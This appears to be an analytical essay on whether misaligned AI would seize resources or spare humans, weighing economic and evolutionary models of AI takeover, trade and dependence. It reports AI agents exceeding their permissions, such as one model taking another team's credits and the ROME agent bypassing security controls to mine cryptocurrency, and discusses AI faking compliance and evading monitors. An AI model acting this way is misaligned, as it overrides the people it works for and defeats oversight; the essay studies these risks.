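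The argument is weaker while people choose which systems get copied. Farmers breed cattle that are easy to handle, and companies now have good reasons to copy AI systems that don't steal from customers. Selection would favour expansion much more strongly if AI systems earned their own money and paid for their own copies. But even while people are choosing, selection could favour systems that only appear obedient, which is one of Hendrycks's main worries.

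### Could an AI have enough?

An AI that accepts any plan above some threshold, instead of looking for the best one, could stop expanding but would have no built-in reason to. The economist Herbert Simon proposed this decision rule in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an AI told to make at least 1,000 paperclips could meet its target by building a second AI that makes as many as possible.

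An alternative is a goal with steeply diminishing returns. Suppose an AI values R units of resources at

R / (R + 1)

so that nine units are worth 0.9, 99 units are worth 0.99, and no amount is worth more than 1. If the AI has nine units and could stake them on a rebellion that might win a trillion, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above 90%. An AI that values every unit equally should take the same gamble at odds of one in a hundred billion.

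Such an AI gets very little from having more, but it can still be a perfectly consistent maximiser, as a researcher who co-wrote one proposal for risk-averse AI notes in a comment on Forethought's newsletter. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training can produce aversion to risk in AI agents. The researchers taught it as a general disposition, without practice questions in the format of the test, in the hope that it would carry over to unfamiliar situations. No experiment can safely test whether it would persist when an AI had a real opportunity to take over.

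Even if it did, the protection would last only as long as rebellion was risky. An AI that was certain to win would still gain by going from 0.9 to almost 1. Bostrom's AI that keeps checking whether it has made 32 paperclips would also gain, but very little. Once its doubt is down to one part in a trillion, the rest of the universe can add at most a trillionth to its score. The slightest concern for people would outweigh that gain, but an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to forgo it.

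Some goals are limited and easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers should often give AI systems what they want in such cases. If an AI wanted its current task marked as a success, for instance, refusing would turn a cooperative system into an opponent over something developers could easily grant. Redwood Research would make exceptions if the AI had behaved dangerously, or if satisfying it made it less useful or risked giving it bigger ambitions. The proposal doesn't work for an AI that wants far more than developers could give it, such as the Sun.

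### Having an incentive and acting on it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks the usual argument is too quick to infer that an agent will do something from the fact that it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems would seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity, which is a stronger claim than that they would find power useful or seek some of it.

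Thorstad looks for an argument that AI systems would keep expanding until humans had nothing left, and doesn't find one. He accepts that developers will give AI systems somewhat wrong goals, but argues that such errors needn't be dangerous. An AI that values green tea slightly too much, for example, isn't a threat to anyone. He also thinks that AI systems now understand instructions too well to pursue a goal in a monstrous way. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

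The bank example is convincing and reveals an important gap in Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning. GPT-4o's answer is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model can recognise a wrong action in conversation. Almost everyone expects that of a capable AI, including a dangerous one. The danger depends on whether the AI acts on that recognition when the wrong action would be useful.

Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He proves that several kinds of power are useful for most goals, but also that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. A veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost raises one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves the others at about 8%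 each.

| | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-please agent (nine good outcomes) | 100% | 92% |
| Hard-to-please agent (one good outcome) | 11% | 25% |

We can't say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent is after.

The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. Tarsney expects most agents that maximise expected utility to find such power tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a lot by trying to get it. If AI systems instead have many rivals and no realistic chance of that much power, he thinks the general usefulness of power may be a relatively poor guide to what they will do. His result therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the kind of AI they fear most, but not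 on AI in general.

### Do current systems take more than they need?

Experiments can now test whether AI agents take resources without permission. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks. Each had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget without approval or running a job on an account with more computing power. The researchers varied the conditions, for example by forbidding or permitting the shortcut, or by making the official procedure impossible.

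The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including some in which the rules allowed it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising shortcut use from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the agents used it much less if it didn't help with the task.

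In one blocked task, a team was 500 credits short. The model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The agents seem to have taken what each job required rather than sought resources in general. GLM-5.1, for example, took 500 credits because it needed 500. However, the tasks were short and had clear endpoints, so an agent with larger ambitions would have had little chance to reveal them. The results also count against Thorstad's reassurance. In 69 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed as shortcuts towards the task, the agent had opened a document setting out the limits and took the shortcut anyway.

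*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a stranger case from the training of ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a configuration error, but the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. It had opened a connection to an outside computer that could get around security controls, and in some cases it had diverted graphics chips from training to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either and its tasks didn't require it.

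Since the agent had no shortfall to cover, this case resembles open-ended acquisition more closely than the budget transfers do. But coins are useful to an agent only if it plans to spend them, and *Let It Flow* reports no such plan. The agent may have happened to produce commands that were common in its training data. The case is good evidence that training can lead to harmful uses of resources that nobody intended, but it provides little evidence of why this happens.

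Language models can also lose track of limits they have accepted. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested them on long, simple exercises that required balance, such as harvesting a resource that grows back or keeping a quantity near a target. The models usually managed a single target well. In longer, more complicated runs, they often began sensibly and then drifted, sometimes maximising one thing and neglecting the rest. One model harvested so greedily that the resource couldn't recover properly, though it never used the resource up. Giving an AI satiable goals may therefore not be enough, because it may understand a limit and still not keep to it.

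None of these systems had the option of taking over the world. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people, noting that a friend who seems to have no ambition may never have had the chance to rule anything. More capable models have also appeared since these tests. The evidence so far shows little sign of insatiable goals in the systems tested, but we can't infer much from it about a superintelligence.

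### How cheap are humans to spare?

If an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, it could leave a gap for Earth. The size of the gap is a matter of geometry. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, d (about 150 million km), and Earth blocks a disc of radius r (about 6,400 km). Earth's share is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (6,400 / 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

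or 4.5 parts in ten billion, the share that Yudkowsky compared to the $77 that Bernard Arnault could easily give a stranger but doesn't.

Arnault does give to charity, as some readers pointed out. One put the total at around $100 million, which would be roughly 0.06% of his fortune. That percentage is more than a million times the share of the Sun's light that Earth needs. Yudkowsky answers that rich people give to causes they have chosen themselves. That seems right, but it means the example can't show what an AI would do, because that depends on whether humans would be among the AI's causes.

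For an AI that can reach other stars, the main drawback of sparing people is probably delay. If it built factories on Earth as fast as it could, their waste heat and other side effects would make the planet uninhabitable, so it would have to build more slowly. Replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He estimated that sparing people would reduce the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth in total.

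Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach as a result. A rough calculation supports this. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach over billions of years. If this takes ten billion years, a month is one part in 120 billion of that time.

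Christiano argues that when sparing humans takes so small a share of an AI's resources, even very weak preferences decide the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods most of them don't believe in, and many other minor concerns. An AI with similarly mixed preferences might easily devote as large a share of its resources to humans. He adds that a weak preference could also count against humans, if the AI slightly disliked having them around or wanted Earth for a particular purpose.

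Greenblatt estimated the odds, while warning that his notes were speculative and took little effort. If misaligned AI systems took over, he thinks there is an 85% chance that they would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motivation wouldn't be enough. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 70% that the systems would have this motivation and that it would be enough. After adding other dangers, including deaths in the takeover itself, he estimated a 25% chance of human extinction and expected about half of all people to die.

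These numbers are not very reassuring, because survival could mean very little. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight motivation to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Or it might scan people's brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. Preserving Earth as well would take more, though probably still under a billionth. An AI could therefore keep humans alive while still displacing them from the whole planet.

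A delay would matter far more to an impatient AI. If an AI values things 10% less for every year it has to wait, a one-month delay reduces the value of what it expects to gain by about 0.8%, which is roughly eight million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over, since much of what it won would come too late to be worth much to it.

### Does slight care lead to a slight share?

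A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy, with a hundred billion stars that the AI could use for something it likes better.

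Greenblatt replied that by slight care he meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources when the choice comes up.

| How the AI values human survival | What it does if survival costs a billionth of its resources |
|---|---|
| Not at all | Takes the resources |
| As a use of matter worth a thousandth as much, per unit, as its favourite use | Takes the resources |
| As a single benefit worth a millionth of everything it could have | Spares people |

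An AI in the middle row cares about people, just as the shopper likes apples, but it always finds a better use for the matter. An AI in the bottom row values sparing people a thousand times more than what it gives up to do so. The small amount of resources people need makes no difference in the top two rows but decides the outcome in the bottom one. The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares leads to the same conclusion. In it, an agent can leave the human region alone if it values that region more than what the region's resources would add elsewhere. The fewer resources it gives up by sparing people, the less it has to care about them, but an agent that doesn't care at all has no reason to give up even a small amount.

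The dispute is therefore about what kind of preferences AI systems will have. Greenblatt thinks the bottom row is quite natural. He says even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Another reader thought it bizarre to expect this of a superintelligence, arguing that people behave this way only because they are bad at reasoning about large numbers, and that an AI with the same weakness would be less capable in general. That explanation seems doubtful, because someone can understand exactly how big a galaxy is and still refuse to commit murder for one.

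Soares has a stronger reply. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he thinks getting it to care about actual people, in a way they would welcome, is almost as hard as giving it good goals altogether. People who protect nature might redesign it if they could, perhaps to end animal suffering. An AI that was fond of humans might similarly replace them with a version it liked better.

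Christiano and Greenblatt make a good case that an AI whose goals look indifferent to humans wouldn't necessarily drive them extinct, because very little care would be enough to spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that something has to produce that care, and that it has to be the right kind. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce it, and Greenblatt's 85% is a guess.

### Would rival AIs hold one another back?

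The discussion so far has assumed that an expanding AI competes only with humans. *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?*, a question on an internet forum, asks whether people might live among many superintelligent systems, much as many species of plankton live together on a few nutrients. Rivals could make each AI more cautious, as Bostrom acknowledged.

But having more competitors doesn't by itself leave more food for the weakest one. In Tilman's model, the species with the lowest R* determines how much food remains, so adding another efficient consumer can only lower that level or leave it unchanged. Rivals help a weaker species only if they limit the strongest one in some other way, as starfish did with mussels on Paine's shore.

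An AI system also loses much more by waiting for humans when it has a rival. Suppose two AI systems of equal size double every month and will eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to their size. Each can pause for a month so that people survive.

| | B pauses | B doesn't pause |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | Half each, of a total about a billionth smaller | A gets a third, B two thirds |
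| **A doesn't pause** | A gets two thirds, B a third | Half each |

An AI that pauses while its rivals do not loses a sixth of everything, around 170 million times the billionth that an AI without rivals would lose by pausing. Caring slightly about humans is no longer nearly enough reason to accept that loss. Greenblatt lists this kind of race as one of the main ways a small motivation to spare people could fail, and Christiano considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

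The two farmers in the earlier example both lost by fighting, so both had a strong reason to look for a truce. In the table, by contrast, each AI ends up with about half whether they both pause or both race, and nearly all the harm from the race falls on the people on Earth. Two AI systems that didn't care about people would therefore have no reason to agree to a pause. If both cared even slightly, they would give up almost nothing by agreeing, provided each could check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

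Rules could limit expansion where individual restraint can't. A fishing crew that leaves fish for next year mostly helps the crews that don't, but a quota for every boat removes that disadvantage if inspectors can count the catch. A limit on how fast anyone may build factories or solar farms on Earth would work similarly, and large factories are hard to hide from inspectors. Hendrycks proposes regulation along with an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AI systems strong enough to restrain selfish ones. As with any other powerful AI, the group's members would have to want to protect people and keep wanting to as they grew. Governments can more easily set limits on construction while AI companies still need their permission to build.

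## Would trade or mutual dependence protect humans?

An AI that didn't care about people might still leave them their farmland if they had something it wanted and it gained more by trading with them than by taking the land. Optimists about AI often cite a result economists have known for two centuries, that a country can trade profitably with its neighbour even if it is worse at producing everything. The result is correct, but it gives much less reason to think trade would protect humans than it seems to.

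### Two countries making hot dogs

Yudkowsky explains the idea with two imaginary countries before arguing against relying on it.

| Hours of work needed for | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs, 45 of them, and swaps 15 for 30 of Freedonia's buns, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, and both end up with the same food as before.

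This works because the two countries give up different amounts of one food to make the other. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2¼ buns and Sylvania could make 1½. If they trade two buns for each hot dog, Freedonia gives up fewer buns than if it made the hot dog itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have made in the same time. Sylvania has a comparative advantage in hot dogs, even though Freedonia makes them faster.

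The calculation compares trading with living apart, not with conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26, so Freedonia would do better to seize Sylvania's fields if it could take them without a struggle and save two hours by farming them. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where trade with the people already there didn't stop Europeans from taking their land. "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on," he writes.

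The calculation also assumes that the Sylvanians can live on what they earn, but nothing in it sets a minimum price for hot dogs. As Yudkowsky puts it, you can sell Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77 only if he values it at more than $77 and has no cheaper way to get one.

### Working horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Even so, *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960, as tractors and motor vehicles gradually became substitutes for horses in every kind of work.

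Suppose a tractor can do a horse's daily work for $5. No farmer will then pay more than $5 for a day of the horse's work. If the horse costs $6 a day to keep, the farmer sells it, even though pulling is still what it does best. Economics writer Noah Smith points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, reissued with clarifications in 2026) that horses needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, both of which had become more valuable for other things. He says food was less of a problem, because calories were getting cheaper.

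The economist John Horton is unpersuaded by the comparison between workers and horses. He argues that horses disappeared from the economy because they could do only one job, while most low-skilled workers do a mixture of things. This is a good reason to doubt that a single invention will make people unemployable, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI able to do the whole mixture would. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level.

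### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

Smith knows about the horses but still thinks people could have plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI became better than they are at everything. His argument depends on computing power being scarce. In his example, a given amount of computing power could do $1,000 worth of medical work in an hour, while a human doctor could do $200 worth. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000 in value, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor treats patients.

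Smith argues that this still holds if computing power becomes more abundant, because a richer society finds more uses for it. As long as some limit applies to AI but not to people, somebody has to choose where to use AI, and the less valuable tasks are left for people. Those tasks could still pay well, since people in a very rich society might readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Smith makes an exception when AI and people bid for the same resources. People don't need computing power, but they do need energy and land. If making more computing power took only more energy, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to produce more AI.

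The earlier comparison between a hectare of wheat and a hectare of solar panels shows how this could happen. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the panels produce electricity worth about $44,000 a year, while the wheat sells for roughly $1,200. The cost of panels and cables currently offsets much of the difference. If panels became almost free and AI could use any amount of electricity, the 20 people who live off that hectare would each have to pay around $2,200 a year for their wheat to outbid the machines, which hundreds of millions of people couldn't afford.

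Smith thinks computing power will probably stay scarce for other reasons. He cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. But in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, when someone asked whether it would be worth investing in turning energy into computing power in the long run, he said he didn't know and that it depended on technology. His hopeful case depends on the answer, so this is a large concession.

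Smith's other safeguard is politics. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* gives two remedies: redistribute the income from AI, or reserve enough natural resources for people. Smith opposes an immediate ban because data centres are driving American economic growth, but he reports that New York and Texas had both paused data centre construction by the summer of 2026. Voters can evidently limit AI's use of resources while people own the AI. Smith's argument assumes human ownership, and he lists AI coming to own the means of production as a separate worry.

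### Would a superintelligence rather tax than steal?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) drops the assumption that people are in charge. The model's superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. Thompson then makes the human position worse in stages.

In the first stage, people can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. They will do so if punishing the theft harms them less than letting it go. If the AI expects to be punished, it buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

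In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes little enough that they don't leave. Thompson compares this to a market in which thieves compete by stealing less.

In the third stage, moving elsewhere is not an option. Suppose people produce 100 units of zinc a year. The AI could take all 100, but people would then have so little reason to work that it could get only 10 a year afterward. Or it could take 30 every year and leave people enough to keep working. Taking everything gains it 70 units now and loses it 20 in each later year, so it does better taking 30 a year if it values each year's zinc at more than about 78% of the previous year's. Thompson expects a machine that can be backed up indefinitely to be at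 least that patient, and warns that designing AI to care only about the short term could backfire by making theft more attractive.

In the last stage, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson borrows this idea from a study of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

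On this account, complete predation happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is too impatient to protect its future income. But Thompson's standard of success is low. Thompson acknowledges that a superintelligence would also avoid complete predation if it enslaved people and gave them food, schooling and healthcare to keep them productive.

The model also leaves out the option that matters most to the resource argument, which is taking the land people live on. In the final stage, the AI can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but it can't take their land or force them to work. Everything worth stealing in the model is something people have to keep producing, which isn't true of sunlight. An AI that covered a farm in solar panels would get just as much energy if the farmer stopped working, so the farmer would have no future output to withhold.

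Thompson argues in a footnote, again from comparative advantage, that people's output would stay valuable because a superintelligence might have more productive work to do than mining zinc. Thompson also suggests that people could pay an AI that needs nothing from them to limit its pollution, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

### Mohseni's threshold

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when exchange could keep people at least as well off as they were before AI. A mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, people get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. The AI is fully productive if x is at least x̄, the share that sustains people's work, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of that level.

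Mohseni uses θ for the AI's independence from people. At θ = 0, the AI can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1, it loses nothing if they stop cooperating. Its dependence on people is 1 − θ.

Let κ be the AI's capability, meaning how much it gets done with each unit of resources. If the AI makes a deal with people, it produces κ(1 − x). If it takes everything and works alone, it produces κθ. An AI that doesn't care about people therefore gains from a deal only if

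1 − x > θ, or x < 1 − θ

People, for their part, need more than x_h, the share that restores their old standard of living. Both sides can gain only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

AI can make x_h small by making people more productive. In Mohseni's calculations, people's welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of the resources and s is the productivity of the resources they hold. Before AI, s and x were both 1, so people's welfare was 1 − e^(−1). They reach that level again when sx = 1, so x_h = 1/s. If AI makes people ten times as productive, they need only a tenth of the resources (x_h = 0.1). The table uses x̄ = 0.05.

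| Independence (θ) | Most the AI would give up (1 − θ) | Can exchange restore the old standard of living? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |

Comparative advantage ensures only that people add something, so θ is below 1. To be worth keeping at their old standard of living, they have to add more than a tenth of what the AI produces. This condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, because a more capable AI gets proportionally more whether it works with people or alone.

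Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI that bargains very hard gives people only the larger of what keeps them working and what they could get by refusing, even if it depends on them completely. In the example, a share of 0.05 gives people a welfare of 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.39, or about 62% of the old level. If refusing would leave them with half the old level, they have to accept 62%.

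Competition between AIs for human partners can raise the share people get, but never above 1 − θ. People who compete to supply the same thing drive the price down. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of the population who control what the AI depends on stay above their old standard of living until θ reaches 0.92, however little the AI cares about anyone. For everyone else to stay above theirs, the AI must care about them a great deal even when θ is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority bargains from a weaker position and has more to lose if talks fail. A coalition that bargained for everyone could narrow it.

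### How much would the AI have to care?

In Mohseni's model, once an AI is fully independent, people can keep their old standard of living only if they can threaten the AI with large enough losses or if it cares about them. When x_h is 0.1, those losses would have to exceed a tenth of the AI's output.

Mohseni measures alignment by α, the weight the AI gives to human welfare, with 1 − α going to its own goal. Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own output and provides them with their old welfare, b_H = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63. It will do this only if α is at least

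κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

With x_h at 0.1, that minimum rises from 0.14 when κ is 1 to 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when it is 100 and 0.99 when it is 1,000. The exact values depend on the units used to measure each side's payoff, but the trend towards 1 doesn't. A more capable AI gives up more by sparing the same resources, so it has to care more.

The trend depends on the AI having an insatiable goal. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. About 42% of them required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, but none did when that value didn't grow. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities, but they show how much the pessimistic results depend on this one premise.

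An AI population that cares about people may also not stay that way. Suppose aligned systems leave a tenth of their resources to people, misaligned ones keep everything, and each type multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned systems and confiscate half the resources of those they catch, misaligned systems lose 15% on average. Aligned systems give up only 10%, so the misaligned ones die out. If monitors catch only 15%, the average loss falls to 7.5% and the misaligned systems spread.

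The danger is greater if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because fewer monitors do their job as misaligned systems become more common. If the detection rate starts at 30%, misaligned systems still die out when they make up less than a third of the population, but take over when they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch.

Mohseni considers the objection that economic growth will make people cheap to support. He accepts that if human productivity rises as fast as AI's capability, the required alignment stays below 1. In the example where the two are equal and the AI has all the bargaining power, the required alignment stays at 0.73. But an independent AI that doesn't care about people still gains by taking what they have, however cheap they are to support.

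One objection is that such an AI might leave people alone. Mohseni replies that people would then keep their old standard of living. That requires an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people use or outbidding them for it. Another objection is that laws could protect people. Mohseni answers that once people can't enforce the laws, either another AI that cares about people or a constraint built into the AI itself would have to do so. This answer is convincing for a fully independent AI, but it barely addresses how long laws could keep AI dependent.

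### Can evolution favour AI that helps people?

Lo and Zhao ask which AI lineages, groups of systems that share the same software and infrastructure, multiply. Helping people takes resources that a lineage could have used to copy itself, and any general benefit to human society also goes to lineages that didn't help. Selection therefore favours helping only if the helpers themselves get something in return.

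In the model, AI systems receive repairs in return for helping people. A software fault or power failure can shut down every copy in a lineage at once. If people restore only the systems that have been useful to them, helping people makes a lineage more likely to survive such a failure.

Suppose such a failure happens in a fraction p of training cycles, and helping people costs a system a fraction c of its resources. If people identify helpers perfectly and unrestored systems are lost, a lineage in which a share f of systems help keeps a share f of its copies after a failure. In a normal cycle, its growth is reduced by the factor 1 − fc. Over many cycles, the fastest-growing lineage is the one that maximises

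p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − fc)

The fraction of systems that help people in the winning lineage is f = p/c, up to a maximum of 1, where p is the chance of a failure in each cycle and c is the fraction of a system's resources that helping takes. If a failure happens in one cycle out of ten and helping takes a fifth of a system's resources, half the systems in the winning lineage help people. A lineage with no helpers grows faster until the first failure, which wipes it out.

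Two things reduce this share. People sometimes restore the wrong systems, and a lineage may be able to repair itself. If people judge correctly with probability s, and the lineage's own repair capacity is a fraction h of theirs, the winning share becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.2 as before, it gives the following results.

| People judge correctly | AI's own repair capacity, relative to people's | Share of systems that help |
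|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 98% | 0 | 0.48 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 98% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.20 |

Some help may not be enough. Lo and Zhao call the minimum share that keeps the human population growing, however numerous AI becomes, f_req. If AI's influence can grow without limit, and β₊ and β₋ stand for the good that a helping system does and the harm that any other system does, then

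f_req = β₋ / (β₊ + β₋)

If a helper does twice as much good as another system does harm, f_req is 1/3. Only the first two rows of the table meet that threshold. In the third row, evolution still favours a good deal of help, but the human population eventually dies out if that AI population can also outgrow it without human support.

In the last row, the AI population can't repair itself, so it never eliminates people in this model. As the number of people falls, fewer are left to restore systems after a failure, so the AI population collapses and the human population recovers.

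### How the insurance fails

An AI lineage can replace human repairs with its own. In Lo and Zhao's model, once self-repair gives more protection per unit of resources than helping people does, selection switches abruptly from favoring help to favoring self-repair. Growth alone can have a similar effect, because if people can carry out only a fixed number of repairs, each system has less to gain from staying on good terms with them as the AI population grows.

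People can undermine the arrangement too. Checking which systems deserve repair takes effort, and people who don't check still benefit from the better behaviour it produces. In the case shown in the table's second row, if half the people stopped checking and restored systems at random, overall accuracy would fall from 98% to 74% and the share of helpful systems from 0.48 to about 0.01. Lo and Zhao find that when the benefits are entirely shared, selection among people eliminates the checkers. Their model leaves out the option of paying inspectors through taxes.

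Harsher punishment can make honest compliance less attractive to an AI than faking it. In one example, complying reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking compliance reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. Honest AIs grow fastest only if the penalty for failing an evaluation is between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Below that range, AIs grow faster by ignoring people, and above it, occasional wrongful punishments slow honest AIs so much that fakers outgrow them. This complicates Mohseni's advice to keep expected punishments high, because the accuracy of evaluations matters as well as the severity of the penalty.

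Chance strongly affects the outcome of some of the simulations. One thousand runs began identically and differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations. Early failures slowed the AI population and gave people time to build up their repair capacity.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 sets of parameters from wide ranges. With no self-repair and no rewards except restoration, the helpful share exceeded f_req in 2.4% of the sets. When people also gave systems they judged helpful a bonus worth 20% of their normal growth, the figure rose to 36.4%. Nobody knows realistic values for most of the parameters, so these percentages aren't forecasts either, but they suggest that rewarding good behaviour in ordinary times could work much better than relying on restoration after rare disasters.

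The model is less useful as a guide to the near future because selection in it is slow. In three worked cases, the AI population typically took 600 to 2,200 training cycles to get close to its final mix, which is 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year. Much faster cycles would shorten this, but companies and governments could change the course of AI long before the population reached that mix.

### When one partner stops needing the other

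Many partnerships between species last because each partner can withhold something the other needs. Bacteria in soybean roots, for example, supply the plant with nitrogen, and the plant reduces the oxygen supply to bacteria that stop doing so. The plant can enforce this exchange because the bacteria depend on the plant. But when a farmer spreads nitrogen fertiliser, the plant needs the bacteria less and houses fewer of them.

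Mohseni gives a more extreme case. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that moved into another cell well over a billion years ago and now provide most of its energy. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, acquired a chemical pathway that made its mitochondrion unnecessary, and then lost the mitochondrion altogether. Working horses similarly lost their place in the economy because they were no longer needed.

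The mitochondria that survived are hardly equal partners. Most of their genes moved to the cell's nucleus long ago, giving the host control over them, much as farmers control their cattle. Mohseni points out that people would be in the position of the mitochondria or the cattle, which those who hope for a partnership with AI want to avoid.

Still, mitochondria have lasted for a very long time, and cells that have lost them completely are very rare, so dependence can be durable when a replacement is hard to find. *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lost its mitochondria, acquired its replacement through undirected evolution. AI companies are deliberately trying to automate the work AI depends on, including chip design and programming, so human labour is unlikely to stay irreplaceable for nearly as long.

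### Why the models disagree

The models give such different impressions partly because they use different standards. Thompson asks whether a superintelligence would take everything, Mohseni asks whether people would be better off than before AI, and Lo and Zhao ask whether the human population would keep growing. An AI that left people at 62% of their old welfare would meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's, though both models could predict that outcome.

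| Model | What the AI gets from people | If it no longer needs this |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Work that frees scarce computing power for better uses | People may be unable to afford energy and food unless governments step in |
| Thompson | Goods that people must keep producing | People may have to pay it to limit the damage it does |
| Mohseni | Labour, institutions and infrastructure | People keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them, has no use for what they have, or fears large losses |
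| Lo and Zhao | Repairs after failures | Selection stops favouring help, and people may die out |

The models also differ in what they assume is scarce. Smith's hopeful case depends on a bottleneck that affects only AI, such as chip factories. Mohseni's model has a single resource that either side can use, which is the situation Smith makes an exception for. People would keep more of their bargaining power if Mohseni's model included a lasting shortage of chips. But if energy could be turned freely into computing power, the doctor in Smith's example would have to compete with data centres for the energy used to produce her food.

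Thompson's optimism about superintelligence depends on people's output remaining worth more than the land and energy they use to produce it. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that this stops being true as AI improves. But a more capable AI isn't necessarily less dependent on people. A brilliant AI that runs on chips only people can make still depends on them, while a much less capable one with its own mines, factories and power stations might not.

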